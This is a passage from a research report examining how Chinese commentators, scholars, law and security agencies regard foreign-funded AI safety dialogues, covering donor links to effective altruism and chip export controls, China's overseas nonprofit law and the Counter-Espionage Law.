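An earlier *China Daily* article, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), covered a public event that Brookings held in January 2025 on its dialogue with CISS. It quoted Xiao, who said that academics and think tanks should go ahead even if the government was not yet ready to discuss AI directly. It also quoted Andrew Forrest, "founder of the Minderoo Foundation", on the superiority of humans to machines, but didn't mention that Minderoo was one of the dialogue's two funders. The reporter may not have known, but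 a newspaper looking for foreign money behind the dialogue would have had an easy opportunity to raise it here.

These articles are written for foreign readers, partly to present China as open to dialogue. The newspaper would be unlikely to insult Brookings while reporting from its building. Chinese-language media for domestic readers can be much harsher about American think tanks.

### Who writes the agenda

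When Chinese scholars object to something about AI cooperation, they usually object to the terms. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, set out three conditions for working with the United States on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides should share what they know about safety, and China would not accept being "folded passively" into American frameworks.
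- **Limited scope.** Cooperation should stick to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.
- **Openness.** A few technological powers should not run AI governance as a closed club, and developing countries must have a place in it.

Cai did not mention conveners or donors. A dialogue with a single American donor could meet all three of her conditions, and a nonprofit that took no money from the US government could break each of them. It could ask Chinese laboratories to explain their safety tests while American ones disclosed nothing about theirs, organise the discussion around American categories of risk, or describe a meeting of two countries as global.

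Xiao raises a related problem in her *Foreign Policy* essay, writing that the United States was shaping many of the proposed agenda items for the official talks, partly because Beijing had not published a clear agenda of its own. The Chinese translation softens this slightly by adding "to some extent".

At least some Chinese policy scholars will adopt a foreign framework if Washington did not write it, so it would be a mistake to read these complaints as hostility to foreign ideas. In the same essay, Xiao proposes organising the official dialogue around three kinds of risk from the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunction and harm to society as a whole). The Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio led that report, with more than 100 experts. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, also relied on the report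 in an essay of 13 May.

The glossary that Brookings and CISS compiled is one answer to this problem. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua, said at the January 2025 event that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". The Chinese side can therefore keep its own terms, which partly meets Cai's first condition.

### Criticism that does mention money

The clearest example of Chinese-language criticism of American think tanks' funding is *Look Out for America's "Independent" Think Tanks* (Ding, 2013), which the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* published in Chinese on 26 January 2013. Ding Jin, deputy director of a research institute on public administration in Jiangsu province, complained that many Chinese scholars believed such think tanks were independent, and gave Brookings as the main counterexample.

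According to Ding, most of Brookings' money came from the Rockefeller Foundation and large companies, while governments supplied no more than a fifth. Ding noted that its chairman, John Thornton, had been president of the bank Goldman Sachs, and that its president, Strobe Talbott, had been deputy secretary of state. Ding used these details to support a conspiracy theory that hereditary financiers behind the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rule the United States and the president is an actor. Ding also cited a British author's account of how the CIA passed money through the Ford and Carnegie foundations to cultivate sympathetic intellectuals abroad. The Carnegie body in that account is presumably the grantmaker, not the Carnegie Endowment. Ding advised Chinese universities to be cautious about joint projects, and the authorities to keep out think tanks that might endanger national security.

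Ding's theory is far-fetched, but people who reject it could still accept one part of its reasoning. Ding knew that Brookings got little of its money from governments but did not find this reassuring, because Ding believed private wealth held the real power in America. SAIF's known donors are also all private. A Western convener may think that taking no government money answers the charge of partiality, but a reader who shares Ding's assumptions would see the private funding as the problem.

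Ding was also arguing against other Chinese scholars, which suggests that favourable views of Brookings were fairly common at the time. Two years later, Qi Ye opened a forum at Tsinghua by describing Brookings and Tsinghua as leaders among the world's think tanks, according to a transcript from the Brookings-Tsinghua Center (2015). The centre, a joint venture of the two institutions, hosted the forum, so praise was to be expected.

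More recent academic work attributes American think tanks' views on China to politics. In *美国智库对华政策的认知、根源及其应对* ("US think tanks' views on China policy, their roots and how to respond"), Zhou Wenxing (2023) of Nanjing University studied 18 experts at six institutions, including Brookings. He found them increasingly hostile to China but still divided on specifics. His explanations include ideology, government service, public opinion and elections, but not donors. He classes Brookings as liberal and close to the Democratic Party, and two of the other five institutions as relatively neutral.

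Zhou recommends more dialogue, including with conservative think tanks that Chinese institutes have neglected. He says that some foreign think tanks care about what he calls so-called "neutrality" and nonpartisanship, and that China should therefore encourage its non-governmental think tanks to join such dialogues or even lead them. He seems to treat neutrality as a foreign preference that China can accommodate by sending a suitable partner, and he doesn't ask foreign hosts to prove that they are neutral. He also expects Chinese think tanks to become better at advising their own government as a result.

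The harshest recent attack came from the Xinhua Institute, a think tank of the state news agency, in a report released at a forum for media and think tanks from developing countries. According to Xinhua's summary (2025), the report accused American think tanks of supplying ammunition for information warfare "at the behest of the U.S. government". The institute raised funding in relation to a grantmaker rather than a think tank. It described the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports political and civic groups abroad, as "nominally independent" and largely dependent on Congress. Xinhua's summary does not mention Brookings, Carnegie or SAIF.

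| Critic | Year | Target | Main objection | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | 2013 | Brookings and similar think tanks | They serve financiers and the US government | Rockefeller Foundation and large companies |
| Zhou | 2023 | Six American think tanks | Growing hostility to China | Not mentioned |
| Xinhua Institute | 2025 | American think tanks and NGOs | They work for Washington's information campaigns | Congress, as funder of one NGO |
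| Cai | 2026 | US government | It defines AI risk frameworks alone | Not mentioned |

Of the two critics who discuss money, Ding was suspicious of private wealth and the Xinhua Institute of public funds from Congress. Together, their objections could apply to almost any American nonprofit, so a convener is less likely to satisfy such critics by changing its donors.

### What silence can show

A few Chinese-language searches pairing the names of Brookings, Carnegie and IDAIS with funding terms found nothing about who funds the AI dialogues. A more thorough search might find something, since much Chinese commentary appears on the messaging platform WeChat, which outside search engines cover poorly. Authors and censors also delete articles.

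If the silence about the conveners is real, it is decent evidence that there has been no public campaign against them. State media attack American organisations by name when they want to, as they have with the National Endowment for Democracy. If Beijing had decided to discredit SAIF or the Brookings dialogue, articles about their donors would very likely have appeared, drawing on the donors' own websites. The silence is weaker evidence that officials approve, since they may have found the dialogues useful enough to tolerate or too small to bother with.

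Participants' silence is weak evidence of what they think of the conveners. A scholar who disliked a host's funding might keep quiet because complaining would be rude, might lose them the next invitation, and would raise the potentially dangerous question of why they had accepted the last one. Jamestown Foundation's *Decoding Beijing’s ‘Colonization of the Mind’ Narrative* describes how nationalist commentators in China attach the label "foreign forces" to people who raise awkward social problems. Jamestown is a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, but the label is familiar in Chinese public life. A participant who announced that a foreign foundation had paid for a meeting would give critics a reason to apply the label to everyone who went.

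The frankest opinions are probably not public. The dialogues are private, and Chinese think tanks write internal reports for officials as well as essays for the public. A CISS scholar could sincerely praise Track II in *Foreign Policy* while giving the ministry a less favorable assessment of the hosts, because a dialogue can be worth attending even if its convener has motives of its own. The published opinions also come mainly from people who accepted an invitation, so they underrepresent those who distrusted the funding enough to decline.

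Participants who say nothing about the funding don't always have an opinion about it. Many may never have looked up who pays, or may assume that every American institution has rich donors and find this one unremarkable.

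## Does a link to effective altruism count against a convener in China?

A link to effective altruism probably does a convener little harm in China at present. It could do more, because Coefficient Giving, SAIF's largest known donor, has also funded American work on keeping advanced chips out of China. Someone could cite both sets of grants to argue that the dialogues and the chip restrictions share a funder and a purpose. A few Chinese writers came close to making this argument in late 2026, but none of them seems to have applied it to the dialogues.

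### One donor, dialogues and chip controls

The argument starts with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to establish it in January 2019, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is about 47 times the total of the funder's published grants to SAIF.

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Two articles in the American socialist magazine Jacobin blamed effective altruists. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists had been key players in the decision. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), by the same writer, described the controls as apparently "carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence was that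 CSET members and alumni held senior White House posts from which they could shape the rules, and had earlier written and spoken about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI.

Other recipients worked on chips. In January 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, republished War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), which urged American officials to bring other chip-producing countries into line with the controls. In May 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, announced a project to investigate how buyers evade the controls and develop a framework for stronger rules and enforcement. IST (2025) named Open Philanthropy in the headline as its supporter.

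| Recipient | Support from Open Philanthropy | Connection with chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million in 2019 | Members and alumni favoured controls, and some held White House posts |
| CNAS | Four grants between 2017 and 2020 | Republished advice in 2023 on bringing in allies |
| RAND | A grant in 2020 | None apparent |
| IST | Support for one project in 2025 | The project aims to strengthen the controls |

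A critic in Beijing could argue, without accusing SAIF's staff of dishonesty, that a donor who fears advanced AI has two ways to slow it down in China. The donor can fund research that helps Washington withhold chips, and meetings where Chinese scientists endorse limits on their own country's models. The obvious example of the second would be the London IDAIS statement, which includes delays for open-weight models.

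### Does a shared donor mean a shared purpose?

A shared purpose is harder to establish than the shared donor, which is documented. In its account of grants up to 2020, Open Philanthropy said it funded CSET because it wanted governments to have better advice on issues such as "great power technology competition", a phrase that would probably not reassure a Chinese official.

In the same account, Open Philanthropy expressed many doubts about which policies would help. It wondered, for example, whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach. It often declined to pursue a goal because it could not tell whether success would be good or bad. These doubts suggest that it had no settled plan to contain China, although a suspicious reader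 could take the remark about states with lower safety standards as a reference to China.

The RAND grant adds little to the case. It paid for work by a researcher named Lohn, which Open Philanthropy files under methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are reliable. RAND's name looks significant on a list of grantees because it is a large American research institute that has long worked for the US military. The list stops in 2020, and any later grants to RAND would matter more than this one.

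The CSET grant is more relevant, though it came almost four years before the controls, under a different president. Jacobin's evidence supports the claim that people from CSET wanted export controls and were well placed to get them, but it doesn't show that the donor asked for them. The United States also had other reasons to act. Zhao Minghao (2023), a professor at Fudan University, explains American chip policy in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("US chip suppression of China from a geotechnology perspective") by citing American fears about military technology, dependence on factories in Taiwan, and China's heavy investment in its own chip industry. Those fears would probably have produced some controls even if CSET had never existed.

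The IST project is the best evidence of a shared purpose, because the donor supported work whose stated aim was stronger controls. Coefficient Giving may well see this project and the dialogues as two ways to reduce the risk of disaster, and have no wish to preserve American power for its own sake, but that distinction may matter little to a Chinese engineer who cannot buy the chips.

### Have Chinese scholars followed the money?

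Chinese scholars who study chip controls read American think tank reports closely. Zhao cites Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington when discussing the October 2022 rules, but doesn't cite CSET or Open Philanthropy there. Han Wenyan and Xiong Yonglan (2024) based an entire paper on CSIS reports to forecast where American export controls would go next. Their abstract covers what CSIS recommends and how China should respond, but doesn't mention who funds the advice.

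CSIS received an Open Philanthropy grant for AI governance in 2020. These scholars were reading CSIS's work and could have looked up the grant, but they wanted to know what Washington would do next.

Zhao's article also shows how a convener could become associated with containment even if it has no ties to effective altruism. Zhao quotes John Allen, a former president of Brookings, from an article on how the United States could "outpace China on technology", so a Chinese reader can connect Brookings with the technology contest through him.

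### What Chinese commentary says about effective altruism

The most developed Chinese criticism of effective altruism's role in AI appeared on 24 November 2026 in The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site. The essay, *原则的延伸与方法的背离* ("Extending the principle, departing from the method"), judges the movement by the standards of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. It names Open Philanthropy, gives its new name, and describes hundreds of millions of dollars in grants for AI safety.

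The author first objects that a handful of connected foundations supply most of the money for AI safety research, which leaves recipients little freedom to choose their own subjects. The author also thinks the movement has taught everyone to see AI risk as a problem of matching a system's goals to human values, which makes job losses, military uses and monopoly over computing power look secondary. Finally, the author says that people move between donors, research groups, AI companies and regulators, and that these groups overlap too much for ordinary disclosure rules to cover. The author blames the structure of the field rather than anyone's personal motives.

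Much of this would apply to SAIF. But the essay's history of grants from the movement covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind's safety team and some universities, and leaves out the research on chips. The author also counts the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain as an advance for the movement's agenda, and notes that China signed the declaration there. A reader could conclude from that history that effective altruists have too much influence over AI safety, without concluding that they work for Washington.

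Other Chinese commentary repeats arguments that Americans were already having. On 5 November the Chinese-language podcast Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) published the first part of an interview about effective altruism, which appeared in text as 钛媒体's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* (2026) ("The philosophy behind AI safety: how does effective altruism influence Silicon Valley?"). A host described how Kevin Bass, an independent researcher, had traced money in posts on X and alleged that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, shares a backer with the company, because Coefficient Giving's Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

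This argument, like the one against SAIF, uses a shared donor as evidence of a hidden interest. The guest, a technology journalist called Afra, dismissed it as a conspiracy theory, arguing that the donors have no secret agenda because they say openly that they want to prevent AI from getting out of control. Afra was more worried that a movement with so much money may begin to decide which problems count as important. The exchange was about American safety evaluators, but it introduced Chinese readers to the habit of asking who funds them.

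The same article reported that the US defence department had publicly called for Americanism instead of effective altruism. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) also describes the Trump administration as singling out the movement. Chinese readers who first heard of effective altruism that autumn may therefore know it mainly as something the American government dislikes. That makes it harder to present as a tool of the American state, although a Jacobin reader could reply that it had more supporters in the previous administration.

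### Anthropic as a possible bridge

Chinese critics can most easily link effective altruism to containment through Anthropic. The Paper's essay notes that the company's founders and early funding overlapped heavily with the movement. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, who joined the company in January 2025. She told *Wired* that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of playing down its ties.

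Anthropic also campaigns openly for limits on Chinese AI. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave the US Senate a statement titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). In a May 2026 paper, the company asked Washington to tighten chip controls and punish "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers.

Chinese critics have mostly attributed this to greed or American power. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argued that Anthropic had expensive models and was trying to weaken cheaper Chinese rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before calling for a slowdown. The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) asked how a company convinced that it was saving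 humanity had come to represent surveillance and hegemony. These critics had good reason to look into Anthropic's background, but they did not base their explanations on its philosophy or philanthropic ties.

*瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' produces a Cold War script"), a *Global Times* commentary that 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) republished, attacked Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, objecting to his demands for a ban on chip sales and action against distillation. It put Amodei in the "tech right", a group of American technologists who, according to Silicon Valley 101, have been fighting with effective altruists over AI safety policy. Someone who had traced Anthropic's links to effective altruism would probably not have chosen that label.

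The nearest thing to a connection is a November commentary on the Phoenix news site, 元变量's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊"德不配位"* (2026) ("Anthropic's biggest risk is that Amodei is unworthy of his position"). It attributes Amodei's support for chip controls to his company's wish to deny computing power to competitors. It also describes a memo, circulated in the White House, about the philanthropic and policy connections of the Amodeis and Karnofsky. The commentary doesn't use the term "effective altruism". The memo criticized Amodei's outlook as too globalist for President Trump's "America First" agenda, which is almost the opposite of the containment charge.

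Chinese critics could still connect these points. They would only need to add that the grantmaker where Karnofsky used to work pays for meetings with Tsinghua scientists.

### How Chinese media treat Western safety writing

Another test of the argument is whether Chinese media distrust Western writing on AI safety in general. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who collected 61 mainland Chinese items about four essays on superintelligence. The essays were Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

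Chinese writers published more than 20 items each on Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", 13 on "Situational Awareness" and only six on "Superintelligence Strategy". Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. In 85% of the items, the writer reported the essay without taking a position on it. One popular technology account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat and he is among the best-known supporters of chip controls.

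Many readers would not have known about that part of the essay. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the items mentioned it, and only 18% of the items on Amodei's essay did. A financial news site published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The study attributes such changes mostly to choices by individual writers and editors, because the originals are freely available in China and some outlets discussed the sensitive passages.

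The article about the study doesn't cover how Chinese writers described the authors' donors or ties to effective altruism. It also doesn't explain how the fellow found the items or whether a second person checked the classification. The fellow's host institution is a former Open Philanthropy grantee, so the study is not an outsider's test of the movement's reputation.

The study still makes it unlikely that Chinese technology writers reject safety arguments simply because of their source. It is weaker evidence about officials, who read other things. It also appeared in May 2026, four months before state media criticized Amodei's slowdown proposal. In a dialogue, a Chinese participant meets the Western authors in person, without an editor to remove the passages about China.

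### Is effective altruism a "toxic brand"?

The claim that effective altruism is a "toxic brand" in China comes from *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a forum post that seems to date from 2023. Its author refers to China as "we" and says they want to build up AI safety research there. The post and the replies are personal testimony from a few people who use an English-language forum, and none of them offers a survey.

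The author objects more to altruism itself than to any of the movement's particular ideas, and advises keeping AI safety well away from it. The replies include some possible reasons. One commenter thought that most Chinese families remember being deceived by people who claimed to be morally superior. Another, giving a personal opinion, mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to the movement whose exchange collapsed in 2022, and saw "cultist egoism" in the movement's attitude to research.

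Chinese commenters on an earlier post by the same author disagreed about what puts people off. One thought the problem was strange ideas such as uploading minds to computers, and that a plain appeal to human survival would work. The author replied that mind uploading was easier to sell than altruism. Another commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young people there who valued altruism. This commenter's interview about AI safety in a Chinese magazine drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments.

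The post is more useful on money than on the brand. Its author wanted someone to hire Chinese researchers to work on AI safety at high salaries, and thought this would give the field prestige. Asked how the Chinese government would react to such a well-funded project, the author said the most likely response was "nothing", despite having called the name toxic. That was a private guess about research jobs, however, and a meeting on national security is more sensitive.

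One critic replied that American restrictions on technology such as chips mattered more than old national humiliations, because Chinese people widely see them as an attempt to hold back the country's development. The critic thought any proposal for a joint slowdown would have to be visibly separate from those restrictions. If that is right, the work on export controls is a bigger liability for Coefficient Giving's grantees than the word "altruism".

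The post's author answered that argument can sway Beijing, but mostly when it comes from Chinese experts. This fits how Tsinghua publicised IDAIS, as a series its own scientists had helped to start. A Chinese scientist deciding whether to accept an invitation can see Andrew Yao's name at once, but would have to look for the grants. The name may well matter more to the scientist, though none of those invited seems to have publicly explained their choice.

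## How do Chinese law and security agencies treat foreign-funded meetings?

A foreign nonprofit that wants to organise an AI dialogue in mainland China generally has to account for its money to the police, although Chinese commentators have shown little interest in who pays for the dialogues. A law in force since 2017 puts foreign nonprofits under police supervision, and a 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law made it riskier to give foreigners unpublished information. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency, has also repeatedly warned the public about foreign nonprofits and scholars, though none of its known warnings is about an AI safety group.

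### The overseas nonprofit law

China's legislature adopted its law on foreign nonprofits, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016), in April of that year, and the law took effect in January 2017. It covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits established outside the mainland, including SAIF, Brookings and Carnegie, when they work on the mainland. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police, was the main drafter, according to NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation. The ministry and the provincial police now register foreign nonprofits and share oversight of them with other departments, including those in charge of national security.

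NPC Observer's record, last updated in August 2025, shows only one amendment, in November 2017. It was probably technical. According to the amended text (2017), it was part of a package that changed eleven laws, including the Accounting Law. A summary of the amended law by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, still includes the bans on political activity and on funding without registration or filing.

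A foreign nonprofit has two legal ways to work in mainland China. It can open a representative office if it has been active abroad for more than two years and a Chinese supervisory unit from an official list approves. Each year, the office must submit a plan and an audited report on the previous year. A nonprofit without an office can instead file a "temporary activity", for which it needs a Chinese partner that is a state body, a people's organisation, a public institution or a social organisation. Companies are not among these, so a technology firm such as Alibaba apparently could not be the partner.

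Foreign nonprofits may not carry out or finance "political activities", which the law does not define. The permitted fields include science and education but not diplomacy or security. A convener would therefore be wise to present an AI safety workshop as a scientific exchange. That is easier for a session on testing methods than for one on how Beijing should regulate open-weight models.

The law also restricts how foreign nonprofits spend and raise money in the mainland. A nonprofit with neither an office nor a filing may not pay anyone there to act on its behalf, and nobody there may accept the job. In serious cases the police can detain the people directly responsible for up to 10 days, including Chinese citizens who knowingly cooperated. Foreign nonprofits also may not solicit donations in the mainland, so a Western convener cannot ask Chinese donors for part of the budget to look less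 Western. A Chinese host can still pay its own share. If that money came from a Chinese foundation, the grant would fall under tighter rules on donations and grant-making from January 2027, which Xinhua described in *China issues revised regulations on management of foundations* (2026).

### A three-day meeting in Shanghai

Suppose an American nonprofit with no office in China wants to hold an AI safety workshop in Shanghai from 12 to 14 April 2027, and a foundation in California has agreed to pay. The law would require roughly the following steps:

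1. The nonprofit finds a Chinese partner, perhaps a research institute in Shanghai, and signs a written agreement with it.
2. The partner obtains whatever approvals state regulations require of it.
3. By 28 March, 15 days before the workshop, the partner files the papers with the Shanghai police. They include proof that the nonprofit legally exists, the agreement, the workshop's purpose, place and dates, its costs and sources of funding, and the partner's approvals and bank details.
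4. The nonprofit sends the money for use in China to the partner's bank account, and the partner accounts for it separately. Read literally, the law would stop the nonprofit from paying the hotel with an American credit card.
5. The workshop takes place under the name on the filing. If the police think that it is political or threatens national security, they can tell the partner to stop it.
6. By 14 May, 30 days after the workshop ends, the nonprofit and its partner report in writing on what they did and how they spent the money.

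The process takes longer than the 15-day deadline suggests, because the partner must have its approvals before it can file. The partner also does much of the work and takes on some of the legal risk, so the nonprofit depends heavily on its goodwill.

The police would receive evidence of who was paying for the workshop, but it might be incomplete. The law requires evidence of "funding sources" without specifying how far back to trace them. The partner might list only the American nonprofit, or might also have to name the foundation in California. If the foundation's money had come through a donor-advised fund, even a conscientious partner might not know the original donor.

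A Chinese state university could act as the partner, since it is a public institution, and the steps would be the same. The steps would differ if the foreign party were a university, because the law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, hospitals, scientific institutes and "academic organizations" to separate state regulations. The ban on political activity still applies to these exchanges. Oxford and Tsinghua could presumably hold a joint workshop this way. It is less clear that SAIF or Brookings could, because neither is a school or a laboratory and the law does not define "academic organizations". Peking University's research office posts the law on its page for managing international scientific cooperation, so administrators at at least one leading university consider it relevant.

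The university might instead host the workshop as its own event, pay for it and invite the Americans as guests. The American nonprofit might then have nothing to file, but it would give up most of its control over the agenda and guest list and would hardly be the convener any more.

SAIF's dialogue series, IDAIS, has met in China twice, in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. It isn't clear which procedure the organisers used. If they filed the meetings as temporary activities, the police received some account of IDAIS's funding and let the meetings go ahead. That would suggest the declared funding was no obstacle, though the police may not have looked up the donors.

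The law covers only activities in the mainland, so most of this paperwork isn't required for a meeting in Hong Kong or in Munich, where CISS held separate dialogues with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in February 2026. Buying a Chinese scholar a plane ticket to Munich probably doesn't count as financing an activity in China, but paying a Beijing institute to write a background paper might, because the institute would do the work there. The Chinese guests would still need permission from their own institutions, and the Counter-Espionage Law would apply to what they disclosed.

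### Why the Counter-Espionage Law matters for talk about AI

The revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, adopted in April 2023 and in force since that July, defines espionage broadly. It covers stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing state secrets, intelligence and any other material "related to national security or interests". This part of the definition expressly covers overseas institutions other than spy agencies, overseas individuals, and Chinese citizens who collude with them, so in principle a think tank could be the foreign party in an espionage case.

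The American law firm Pillsbury explains that the revision extended the protection given to state secrets to information related to national security and interests. A scholar can usually find out whether a document is classified, but will find it much harder to tell whether an unclassified remark is "related to" the national interest, especially since the law defines neither security nor interests.

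Discussing a published paper is unlikely to count as illegally providing information, but safety experts learn most from what laboratories have not published. Suppose an American at the Shanghai workshop asks a Chinese engineer how a company checks whether its newest model can find software vulnerabilities. The company may have published the method, but perhaps not the results for an unreleased model or the ways in which its safeguards failed. An official could easily connect those results with national security. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the general connection in a September 2026 article on AI risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen described AI's growing ability to discover vulnerabilities as a disruptive change in cybersecurity.

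The engineer could not be sure in advance whether the information was a state secret or intelligence. If an investigation suggests a crime, national or provincial secrecy officials make that decision after the person has spoken.

The law also gives the engineer's employer reasons for caution. A dean may get little credit for a useful workshop and be blamed for a leak. Every public institution must take precautions against espionage and educate its staff about them. "Key entities" that the state considers vulnerable must also supervise employees and check on some former employees. State security officers can order a negligent institution to correct its failings and call in its leaders for a talk, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq.

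The MSS can also stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it thinks the person may harm national security abroad, and can refuse entry to a foreigner who may endanger national security in China. Neither power requires proof of past wrongdoing. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists such restrictions among the measures added to the law in 2023, but notes that other Chinese legislation already contained most of them. The revision may therefore have expanded the agencies' powers less than the new text suggests.

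The Chinese government presents the revision of the Counter-Espionage Law as ordinary protection against spies. Zang Tiewei, a spokesman for the legislature, said it would raise public awareness of the law and safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests, China Daily reported. A year after the revision took effect, Liu (2024), in *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*, credited the security agencies with stopping several foreign operations, including one by Britain's MI6. No case of the law being used against an AI dialogue has surfaced publicly.

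Prosecutors may also soon be able to bring public-interest lawsuits against foreign organisations whose unlawful acts harm the national interest. China Daily's *Revised draft law to secure natl interests* (2026) described this proposal in June, and the legislature adopted the law on 6 November, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). If the final text kept the provision, a foreign nonprofit that broke Chinese law could face a civil suit as well as police action.

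### Public warnings from the MSS

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) often publishes warnings on WeChat. *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (Purbrick, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, refers to 269 posts on subjects from part-time jobs to smart televisions. Several posts concern nonprofits or academic exchange, but none of those listed here names a foreign organisation.

| Date | Cover described by the MSS | Information sought | Foreign party |
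|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Research and environmental protection | Data on nature reserves | Unnamed professor, university and nonprofit |
| 20 March 2025 | Surveys, academic exchanges, hobby groups | Weather, earthquake and marine data | Unnamed spy agencies |
| 11 May 2025 | Joint academic publication | A company's internal data | "K", from an unnamed nonprofit |
| 27 August 2025 | Academic exchange and paid consulting | Classified data | Unnamed intelligence agencies |
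| 7 June 2026 | Paid photography and research tasks | Details of military and electronic equipment | Unnamed spy agencies |

The 2024 warning is the most direct about nonprofits. Dang (2024) reported in *Alert raised over NGO theft of 'green data'* that the ministry described a foreign university that worked with the managers of a nature reserve in south-west China, with support from a foreign nonprofit. The foreigners allegedly used inducements, including sex, to get local staff to hand over data. They also installed weather stations and infrared cameras. The ministry said the nonprofit was helping "a certain Western country", which it didn't identify.

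The May 2025 case is closer to what might happen at an AI dialogue. In Global Times' account, *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar providing sensitive data* (2025), a young university scholar called Li met K through an exchange programme. Li wanted to publish in prestigious journals and offered K access to data from a joint project with a company. K asked for specific data and kept asking after Li explained that the data were sensitive. Li then placed a student at the company as an intern to collect them. State security officers stepped in before the data left the country.

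A Chinese scientist at an AI workshop might also want foreign recognition and have access to a company's unpublished results. But Li's case centered on a request for data that both people knew was restricted. A convener that asks only for published methods is acting differently, even if it has a foreign sponsor and invites scholars abroad.

Other warnings describe a gradual approach. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys* (2025) described networks that start with a harmless questionnaire, invite the most useful respondents into a professional group, and then reward them for sharing data. In the August 2025 post, a researcher called Zhang accepted paid consulting work from someone Zhang had met while visiting a foreign university, and eventually sold secrets. A volunteer for a biology magazine became suspicious of a similar request,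 called the MSS hotline and received a reward. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) covered the June 2026 warning about "jigsaw-style" collection, in which a client who claims an academic purpose assembles sensitive knowledge from many small pieces.

The ministry also warns that going abroad can carry risks. *China reveals how a student was recruited by a foreign spy agency* (Xu, 2025) recounts the case of Hao, a doctoral student who applied for a visa to attend an academic conference. The embassy official who offered to help was an intelligence officer, and Hao later leaked secrets from a job in a core government department. *China's spy agency warns of foreigners posing as scholars*, in the South China Morning Post, covers an undated post in which the ministry warned of foreign "scholars who conduct no real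 research", a description that could fit many people who organise conferences.

Outsiders cannot check most of these stories because the ministry withholds the foreign parties' names and often the locations. The stories are better evidence of what the ministry wants people to fear than of how often foreign nonprofits steal data.

The MSS has other targets when it writes about AI. In a September 2026 article in a journal of China's internet regulator, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but didn't allege that anyone had used them against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the article as a call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Accounts of the article mention hostile forces and foreign intelligence services, but none mentions a safety nonprofit. The ministry isn't hostile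 to international work on AI risk as such, since its own recommendations on AI in November 2023 included promoting global governance, according to Vanessa Cai's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*.

### The official reasoning

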